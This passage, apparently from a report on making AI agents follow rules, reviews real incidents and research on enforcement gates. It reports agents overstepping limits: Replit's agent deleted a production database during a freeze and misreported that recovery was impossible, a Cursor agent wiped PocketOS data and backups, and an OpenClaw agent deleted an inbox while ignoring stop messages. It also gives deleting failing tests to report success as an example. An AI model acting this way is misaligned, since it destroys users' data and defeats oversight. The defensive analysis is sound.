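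Duplicate research is harder to recognise. When an agent tries to save a new research document, another gate searches the existing ones for similar content. If it finds any, it blocks the save until the agent names the earlier work. The gate found a duplicate that a manual search had missed, but only about one in eight of its blocks was correct.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Here the agent has to look at a few documents and name them before it continues, which is little work compared with repeating days of research. The same error rate would be too high for a gate that stopped the work until a human replied.

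All of this evidence comes from one firm, with one family of models and AI-made labels, and covers only failures that somebody caught. The firm was also repairing the system while measuring it. The results are most useful as a warning about how to count failures, and they don't show how often agents elsewhere ignore their rules.

### A code freeze with nothing behind it

The calligraphy firm's failures were mostly small and recoverable, but in July 2025 a programming agent broke a plain instruction with much worse results. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the project's live database during a "code and action freeze". The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over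 1,190 companies.

The freeze was a written policy that, according to SaaStr's own account, Replit's architecture made impossible to enforce. Replit also used a single database for both development and production (the version that real customers use), so the agent could reach the live data whenever it worked on the app, and only its compliance with the policy protected the records.

According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) places his remark about the eleven warnings beside a different violation, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. On 20 July, Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. Restating a rule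 seemed to help the forum user whose lead agent kept assigning tasks, but it did not stop Lemkin's agent from breaking the freeze.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, and that it had violated his explicit instructions. The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and such text is a poor guide to what produced the earlier command. An agent that had failed to notice the rule could write the same apology once someone pointed it out, so the apology doesn't prove that this agent recognised the rule and overrode it.

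The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then restored it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. In the calligraphy firm's terms, that mistake belongs to the "missing" class, and giving the agent more text to read was a sensible fix. More text would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent already had the instruction.

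Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so the exact order of instructions and commands is uncertain. Masad acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this was unacceptable and "should never be possible".

### What Replit built afterwards

Replit's main response was to separate the development database from the production database. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta, with a development database that users and the agent can experiment on by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, it can still view the live data through a read-only replica.

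The agent's work reaches the live database only when the user publishes the app. If the agent has added or deleted tables in the development database, Replit flags any change that could remove live data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. A user who approves the change without reading the warning can still lose live data. For example, according to the documentation, Replit drops the data in a renamed table or column unless the user confirms that it is a rename.

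This control would have saved Lemkin's records however the agent behaved, but it does not enforce a freeze. The agent could still change code against instructions, though with less at stake. Masad also promised a mode for planning without touching the code, and Replit later launched one. The announcement, as copied on PulseAugur, describes Plan Mode as a space for discussion that starts no changes to the codebase. SaaStr, writing while Replit was still developing the mode, doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze. Plan Mode amounts to a freeze while the user stays in it if Replit withholds the editing tools, but Lemkin's objection still applies if the mode relies on a prompt.

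Separation protects only what it covers. An app on Replit may use an outside database whose connection details are stored in the project, and an agent that can read and use those details might be able to change the data there.

Something similar happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, on 24 April 2026 the programming agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in a single command.

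PocketOS already had the kind of separation that Replit introduced after Lemkin's loss, but the agent obtained an access token that worked on both sides of it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed such faults more than the model's decision. The hosting company, Railway, let a single API call erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the data.

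The agent also had written rules. In a copy of his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says that when he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the specific safety rules it had broken. The news reports are based largely on his account. If his account is right, any one of three changes that don't require the agent to remember a rule could have prevented or limited the loss: a token that worked only in staging, a confirmation step outside the agent's control, or backups stored elsewhere.

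### An instruction lost in a summary

Lemkin's and Crane's agents apparently still had their instructions when they broke them. An agent can also lose an instruction during a run. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent built with the OpenClaw software to go through her email. Goldman (2026) reported that it deleted her inbox even though she had told it to wait for confirmation.

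In the post Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a full context with a summary, and the summary left out her instruction.

Compaction may not fully explain the agent's behavior. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and might have missed one. The lost instruction also cannot explain why the agent ignored the messages she sent over three minutes telling it to stop, and kept deleting until she ran to the computer. Perhaps the agent did not read those messages while its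 commands were running, just as Claudius completed the Amazon purchase before it saw Seymour Cash's message.

A gate on the delete function that only Yue could open would have dealt with both problems, regardless of what the summary contained or when the agent next read its messages.

### How a limit stops governing the work

Yue's lost instruction is an example of constraint drift, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* as the loss of a safety constraint's "operational force" as work passes through a multi-agent system. A constraint has operational force when it is available at the moment of action, it is attached to the authority under which the agent acts, a check can compare it with the action's effect, and somebody can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

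A rule can change meaning as agents pass it on, even while its original wording remains in the prompt. Suppose a user asks a team of agents to fix a login fault and forbids them to delete files outside the login module. The lead agent reads the rule but summarises it as an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. A second agent receives only the summary and deletes a failing test outside the module because the test looks irrelevant to the fix. The user's rule has been broken even though each agent followed the text it received. The lead's prompt still contains the original rule, its final message is accurate as far as it goes, and every remaining test passes.

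Li and colleagues describe five forms of drift, which can overlap:

| Form | Example in a programming team | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary blurs a ban on deleting files | Nothing |
| Authority | Permission to inspect a file becomes permission to edit it | Nothing |
| Information flow | A secret key appears in a message between agents | Leaks in recorded runs |
| Accountability | A log shows a deletion but not who authorised it | Whether a check could leave a usable record |
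| Utility | An agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success | Nothing |

Yue's case fits the first form, and so does an incident at the calligraphy firm. The firm had corrected a fact in three places, but agents kept using the old version because one outdated banner still stated it. The firm now deletes every copy of a refuted claim when it corrects one. In the earlier cases, the closest evidence for the second form, delegation, is the lead agent that was asked about a book and told its sub-agent to look for a film, although that agent changed a question rather than a safety limit.

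To prevent drift, Li and colleagues propose storing constraints outside the conversation. Each rule becomes a signed record with a version, a scope, an expiry date and a check that code can run. An agent that delegates a task passes on a limited permission with the task description. Before any critical action, the harness confirms that the agent has the current rules, that its permission covers the action, and that the action passes every rule's check. It then logs the decision and the reason. In the login example, the agent that repairs the fault could write only inside the login module, and the harness would block deletion of the test regardless of what was in the summary.

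Li and colleagues show that any action that passes the system's checks must have satisfied the encoded rules. They assume that every critical action is checked and that each test judges the action's effect correctly. The result follows almost by definition from those assumptions, and Kaptein and colleagues needed a similar assumption for their own checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" may never become a test, and that a program can miss an action's side effects. They would leave some rules to written policy and human review, and reserve the strict checks for actions such as deleting files or sending data outside.

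### What the replay measured

The paper's one empirical study concerns leaks of private information. Li and colleagues took 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark covering healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, and calculated what would have leaked under different protections:

| Protection | Leaks in final answer | Leaks between agents | Leaks into shared memory | Leaks anywhere |
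|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on all three channels | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

More than two thirds of the runs still leaked something internally, though a developer who looked only at final answers would think the filter had solved the problem. This is good evidence for placing checks inside the system as well as on its output.

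The leak rates are weaker evidence for constraint drift because they do not show whether the agents stopped following a privacy rule during the run or never followed it in their messages. Li and colleagues also applied the protections to finished runs, so no agent had to continue its work without the information that the check removed. An agent in a live run might have asked for the information again, found another channel or failed at the task.

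They did examine one cost, the loss of permitted information. The strictest policy they tried let no forbidden information through, but it also removed all the permitted information from the final answers. A more selective policy kept all the permitted information and let 1.7% of the forbidden information through. For a gate to filter information this way, somebody has to specify which fields each recipient may see.

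To measure drift itself, researchers would have to follow a single rule through a run and record, after each summary or handover, whether it reached the next agent intact and whether that agent obeyed it. If the rule is lost or altered along the way, storing it outside the conversation and inserting it before each action might be enough. Most of the calligraphy firm's failures suggest instead that the rule arrives and the agent ignores it, in which case only a check on the action will help.

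### Drift in a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) studies a related problem, the gradual decline of a multi-agent system over hundreds of interactions, using 847 simulated workflows rather than working agents. Rath modelled the workflows on the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. In these simulations, agents began to drift after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% in stable systems but 50.6% in drifting ones.

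A simulation that assumes agents get worse as their history grows will produce agents that get worse. The paper's very small p-values show only that the simulated difference exceeds the simulated noise. Rath calls the results projections in most places, but the limitations section refers to financial services data and 18-month observation windows, so a reader could mistake the results for field data.

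The simulated decline also speeds up after about 300 interactions, but in the real programming sessions of *ContextEcho*, the shift in the models' tone did not grow after the first checkpoint. This is a reason not to assume that drift accelerates, though it does not refute Rath, because tone differs from task success.

Developers might still find the paper's list of 12 things to monitor somewhat useful. One of them, role adherence, is the mutual information between agents and types of task, which measures how well the agent predicts the type of task. It is zero if every agent is equally likely to do every type of task, and highest if each agent has its own. A fall would be a sign that roles were blurring. But the measure doesn't account for which agent is supposed to do which task, so it would not change if the coder and the reviewer swapped roles completely.

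## Turning written rules into checks in code

When agents keep breaking a rule, the developer can write software to enforce it instead of adding another sentence to the prompt. Someone then has to turn the rule into a condition that a program can test. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls rules that rely on the prompt alone "Pretty Please" policies, because the developer can only ask the model to comply. Baracaldo sorts policies by how exactly people can define them and how firmly software can enforce them. Nobody can write an exact test for flattery, so a policy against it has to rely on a model's judgement. But a ban on deleting a production database is concrete enough for ordinary access control to enforce, and Baracaldo considers it a mistake to leave that ban to the prompt. The prompt can still state the rule as guidance.

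### From a sentence to a blocked command

Many software projects keep an instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that programming agents read at the start of a session. A common line tells the agent to run the tests before committing (saving changes to the project's permanent history with Git). In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns such lines into checks inside the operating system. One of their examples comes from the cc-connect project.

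The sentence leaves out most of what a check needs, such as which command runs the tests. An agent therefore reads the project's files first, then writes the rule in a small language designed for the purpose:

| What the check needs | What the cc-connect rule specifies |
|---|---|
| Whose actions count | Anything started by the program `claude`, directly or through another program |
| "Committing" | Running `git` with the argument `commit` |
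| "Run tests" | `go test` has finished and reported success |
| "Before" | The tests ran after the latest change to any file of Go code |
| What happens otherwise | Stop the program and tell the agent to run the tests |

The rule is stricter than the sentence in one way, since it requires the tests to pass as well as run. It is looser in two ways that the person who wrote the sentence might object to. It accepts `go test` with any further arguments, so testing one small part of the project is enough, and it doesn't require a new test run after a change to a file that isn't Go code.

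The next decision is where to put the check. A harness that inspects only tool calls can miss a Git commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane puts the check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program, open a file or use the network. The kernel labels the agent's program, and every program it starts inherits the label, so a commit made through a script still counts as the agent's.

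Suppose the agent edits the payment code and runs the tests, which pass. It could now commit, but it first corrects another line in the same file, then runs a release script that commits the changes. The new edit has invalidated the earlier test result, so under this rule ActPlane kills Git just after the script starts it. ActPlane can also block an operation before it happens, which leaves no gap between the check and the action, or only notify the agent.

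The agent also needs to know why the commit failed. An operating system normally returns only "permission denied", which an agent could mistake for a technical fault. ActPlane passes on the reason written in the rule, so the agent can run the tests and commit again.

Compliance is enforced, in Kaptein and colleagues' sense, only for rules loaded before the agent starts, which the agent cannot remove. Rules the agent writes for itself during the run depend on its cooperation, because it could write weak rules or none. An agent can also add limits for its sub-agents, but it cannot remove any it inherited.

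### Which written rules software can check

To see how many rules could go through these steps, Zheng and colleagues collected 84 instruction files from 64 popular software projects in May 2026. The files contained 2,116 separate statements. About a third only described the project, and the other 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. These fell into four kinds:

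| What the rule concerns | Example | Share of the 1,361 |
|---|---|---:|
| Reasoning, communication or style | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | 17% |
| The contents of a file | "Prefer const over let." | 38% |
| A single action | "Never push to main directly." | 29% |
| The order of actions, or where data goes | "Run the full test suite before committing." | 16% |

The last two kinds make up the 607 rules that Zheng and colleagues consider enforceable by the operating system. Another 520 concern what a file contains, and these are better suited to linters, which are programs that inspect source code. The remaining 234 concern how the agent thinks or writes to people, and no event in the operating system shows whether the agent followed them.

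Only 26% of the rules about files or actions name every command and path that a check would need, so a ready-made library of checks would cover about a quarter of these rules. For most of the rest, someone has to look up the missing details in the project, and 9% depend on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval."

Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. The survey also provides little information about roles, because it did not count role rules separately. "The reviewer may not edit code" would probably count as a rule about a single action, provided the operating system can distinguish the reviewer's programs from the coder's.

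GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules into code that ActPlane's compiler accepted, at about three cents per rule. The compiler checks only a rule's form, so a rule that compiles can still forbid the wrong thing.

### A comparison of four kinds of check

Zheng and colleagues then took 38 of the 607 rules and had an agent produce five recorded runs for each, 190 in all. In two of the five, the agent obeyed the rule, although one of these runs was meant to look like a breach. In the other three, the agent broke the rule directly through a tool, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless from outside.

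The evaluation compared ActPlane with a language model that judged every tool call, pattern matching on the text of the calls, a system called FIDES that tracks how information flows between calls, and a version of ActPlane without its explanations. The agent under test ran on Qwen3.6-27B and could take up to five more steps after any intervention. A breach counted as caught only if the agent learned of it and could work towards compliance, so the misses include some breaches that the software had stopped.

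| Check | Breaches caught (of 114) | Misses | False alarms (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model judges each call | 44 | 70 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matching | 38 | 76 | 28 | 45.3% |
| Information-flow tracking (FIDES) | 41 | 73 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 87 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 28 | 18 | 75.8% |

The first three results are poor, since a check that flagged every run and always got the agent to comply would have been right in 60% of cases. But the test also put those three systems at a disadvantage, because two thirds of the breaches involved scripts or disguised files, and ActPlane's lead came mainly from these. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. A project whose agents seldom act through scripts would therefore gain less from moving its checks into the kernel.

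With explanations, the agent moved towards compliance in 98% of the breaches that ActPlane detected. Without them, ActPlane detected almost as many breaches, but the agent complied in only 31% of them.

The explanations also account for most of the false alarms, which fell from 18 to 1 when Zheng and colleagues removed the explanations. This is probably because many of the rules only notify the agent, and a notice without text has no effect. Two thirds of the clauses in the full set of 607 rules only notify. Much of ActPlane's benefit may therefore come from well-timed written reminders, like the role field in the hotel conversations, rather than from blocking.

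Rules that were too narrow or too broad caused most of the errors. When the translating agent saw the 28 missed breaches and revised its rules once, the new versions caught 26 of them. This shows that developers can repair such rules after a failure, but not how well the repaired rules would catch new breaches.

Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that tempt an agent to do harm. It stopped 78 of the 106 harmful outcomes that occurred without it, but intervened in 16% of the tasks that had caused no harm without it. Some of the remaining harm was in the contents of a chat message or file, and some came from actions inside a separate service, which the kernel check could not reach. A rule that identifies Git by name also misses other programs that do the same job. Structural boundaries can fail in practice too. METR, an organisation that evaluates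 AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### What gates do to the results

A gate that blocks forbidden actions can make an agent more useful, because sometimes the forbidden action is what ruins the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline part of τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work. The booking software in that test will cancel any existing reservation, even when the airline's written policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error.

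Reddy and colleagues added four gates that compared each proposed change with the booking records. One checked whether the customer was entitled to cancel, and another checked whether the agent had read a record before changing it. The gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 29.6% to 42.0% of runs. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

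Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 14% to 33%. On the other 24, it rose from 47% to 52%, which could be chance. The gates were especially useful against customers who lied. In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation, and the agent handled it correctly in all 16 runs with gates but in at most one of 16 without them.

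The gates differed greatly in quality. The cancellation gate blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were part of the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but their figures make this uncertain. Removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, even though one of them had never blocked anything wrongly. These small differences may be mostly noise.

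A gate can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. Gates add nothing when the tools already enforce the rule. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools reject many forbidden changes, the number of successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, partly because a badly written gate refused corrected attempts. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well as the gates, or how much of the gain came from the explanations the gates returned.

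*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compares written rules with a check in code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both proposed a plan for each of 200 real incidents from a financial firm's security team. They built each plan from a list of five actions, two of which, isolating a computer and restoring it, needed approval. Without the rules in the prompt, 36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT-5.2's contained an unapproved action. Adding the same policy text to both prompts raised Claude's rate to 87% and lowered GPT-5.2's to 47%.

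Barbieri and colleagues then ran the plans through a program that removed every unapproved action, 466 in total. Violation rates fell towards zero for both models, with or without the policy text. This is true almost by definition, because the program removes exactly the actions counted as violations. In practice, it means the firm no longer has to know how a particular model will react to the wording of its policy.

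Claude's increase resembles GPT-5 Mini's in the Cournot market, where the ban on collusion may have drawn attention to a profitable idea. Another possible explanation is the answer format. The models were drafting plans for an analyst to review, and their answers could contain only a list of actions. A model given the rule "restoring a computer needs approval" might list that action so that the analyst can approve it. If so, part of the 87% is due to the format having no field for requesting approval.

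The program removed 466 actions, none of which the firm's own analysts had taken in the same incident. This is only weak evidence that it left useful work alone, because the study had no separate approval records to show whether any of the removed actions would have been acceptable. The policy also had rules about required steps and their order, but no plan broke them, so the experiment tested only the approval rules.

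### Errors in translation

The baggage gate shows what happens when a person encodes a rule badly. Language models make such mistakes too, and Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted them. They had an open model, gemma-4-26B, read the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench five times each and propose rules for gates. A program then compared each proposal with the list of available tools, looking for rules that could not work:

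| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks the very tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the customer's confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on information that the tool does not receive | 8 | 1 |
| Requires a step that no available tool can perform | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool and cannot be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Defective proposals | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

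The retail policy tells agents to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a gate that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look customers up and so authenticate them. No conversation could have got past it. A human employee would never read the sentence that way, but a gate has no common sense to fall back on. The repair is mechanical:

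tools to block = tools named in the rule − tools that can satisfy its condition

Yu, Kim and Choi found the same types of defects in rules from a larger, frontier model, including one rule that would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools. Their program checks rules one at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other one needs.

Some mistranslations pass every check of form. The model turned the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is when a company should send one. Yu, Kim and Choi found this error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. Any developer with records of past runs can do the same before switching on a gate, though the method provides little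 information about situations that the records do not contain.

After these repairs, the gates cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tests and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tests. Yu, Kim and Choi counted violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules to avoid judging the gates by their own. With the gates, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, but it completed more tasks without a violation, 47.6% compared with 32.4%. More than half of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tests were of two rules that the translation had left out.

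The gates interfered much more with ordinary work in another test, in which attackers planted instructions in Slack messages that an agent read. After a repair broadened one rule, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The rule blocked messages to anyone the user had not named, and much of the legitimate work involved people the agent found by reading.

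Omissions are harder to notice than bad rules, because a missing check never blocks anything. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the clearest figures for how much a model leaves out when it writes rules. Each rule in the system has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the software asks the user to confirm. When OpenAI's o1 wrote such rules for simulated household robots, 95.56% of the alarms were correct (precision), but the rules caught only 70.96% of the dangerous cases (recall). o1's rules also caught 87.26% of risky computer code and prevented self-driving cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios.

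With a recall of 70.96%, 29.04% of the dangerous cases go unchecked. If a run contains five of them and each has the same independent chance of being caught, the rules catch all five with probability

0.7096⁵ ≈ 0.18

The code reviewer from the opening example, with 200 decisions and a 1% breach rate, had a 13% chance of a clean run. A gate with o1's recall would cut the breach rate to 0.29%, so

0.9971²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

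This is a large improvement, but a gate that stopped nine in ten attempts reached 0.82. The calculation again assumes that misses are independent, but a danger that no rule covers gets through every time.

Rules that are precise in a test can still give many false alarms in use. Suppose half of the test cases were dangerous. For every 1,000 dangerous cases, o1's rules would have given about 710 correct alarms and 33 false ones, so they would have wrongly flagged 3.3% of the safe cases. If only one action in a hundred is dangerous in ordinary work, 10,000 actions would produce about 71 correct alarms and 326 false ones, and precision would drop to 18%. This is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues used their own mix of cases. But 18% is close to what the calligraphy firm saw with its gate against duplicate research, where one block in eight was correct.

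### When correct work cannot get through

A false alarm does the most harm when the agent has no way to satisfy the gate. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) reviewed 147 recorded failures on a commercial platform whose agents write, test and repair software. In 12 of them, the platform's own checks had blocked correct work. The agent tried to comply, received the same refusal again, and continued until it had used up its budget.

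In the most damaging case, the platform attributed a fault to the wrong files and then restricted the repairing agent to those files. The agent could not read or change the file that contained the fault. It took 107 turns without making an accepted change, and the platform lost that part of the program. In another case, a check rejected a standard way of writing code 16 times across four services, although the makers of the software framework recommend it.

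One check was meant to stop agents that were making no progress. It compared the faults reported after each round of repairs, but for one type of repair it recorded only the name of the failed test, which stayed the same however many faults the agent had fixed. The check therefore stopped every such repair in the third round. In one run, all six components were working at one point, but only three were working at the end. A developer who reads only the outcome can't tell an agent stopped this way from one that failed, and so may blame the model and add another restriction.

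Shaikh and colleagues now test the gates too. Whenever the platform starts, it runs 13 gates on examples of correct work, and does not start if any gate rejects one. This takes about 36 milliseconds. They also deliberately reintroduce the faults that a check should detect, and delete any check that still passes despite them. Both tests take little enough effort for a small team to copy, provided it keeps a few examples of correct work for each gate.

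Another remedy needs more care. The platform now gives an agent a file outside its permitted area if the agent asks twice, on the assumption that the diagnosis behind the limit was probably wrong. In one run this happened five times, once for the file that had caused an agent to fail the day before. This makes sense when the limit is based on a guess about where a fault lies, but it would be a bad way to keep a reviewer from editing code, because the reviewer could get access by asking again.

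The 12 cases come from one platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed them. The failures in its log were those interesting enough to write down, so other developers should not expect the same rate of 12 in 147. The cases do show that a gate needs its own tests and a way for a blocked agent to reach someone who can overrule the gate.

### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Better translation and testing cannot fix every rule, because some rules ask for something that blocking cannot produce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) sets out the limit for a monitor that watches a program's steps and can halt it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.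 If a run breaks such a rule, there is a definite step at which it does so:

a run breaks the rule → some opening part of the run already breaks it, whatever follows

Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. If it has not happened yet, it might still happen at the next step, so the monitor can never detect a violation, and halting the run would cause one.

"Do not edit tests" is a safety property, because a run breaks it at the first change to a test file. A monitor that knows which files are tests can refuse that change. As with other written rules turned into checks, an agent could still obey this one and defeat its purpose by changing a setting so that the failing test no longer runs. The developer can forbid that too, but only after someone has thought of it.

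The cc-connect rule ensures that an agent can't commit without running the tests. Although it seems to require running them, an agent that never commits anything never breaks the rule. Developers can turn many duties into safety properties in this way, by choosing a later action that the agent will try to take and blocking it until the agent has done its duty.

The rule "Delegate when a specialist is better" is hard to turn into a check in code. A lead agent that has not delegated after 50 steps may still do so at step 51, so no step clearly breaks the rule. Checking whether a specialist is better would also require comparing a run in which the lead keeps the work with one in which it hands the work over, and the monitor can observe only the run that takes place.

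A developer can enforce a cruder rule, such as "no changes to the billing code until the billing specialist has started". The lead could satisfy this rule by starting the specialist with a useless message, and then do the work itself. If the developer also removes the lead's access to the billing code, the lead can't do the work, but it may still fail to pass it on, as happened with the knowledge-base article in EntCollabBench.

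Later theoretical work found that monitors that can add or hold back actions can also enforce some liveness properties. A harness can do this. For example, it can call the billing specialist itself whenever a request mentions an invoice, which turns that part of the system into a fixed workflow. The specialist then always gets the work, including small jobs that the lead would have done better alone. If the developer wants the lead to choose case by case, the developer can only influence the model's choice, for example by describing the specialists more precisely, which improved delegation in MS-Eval.
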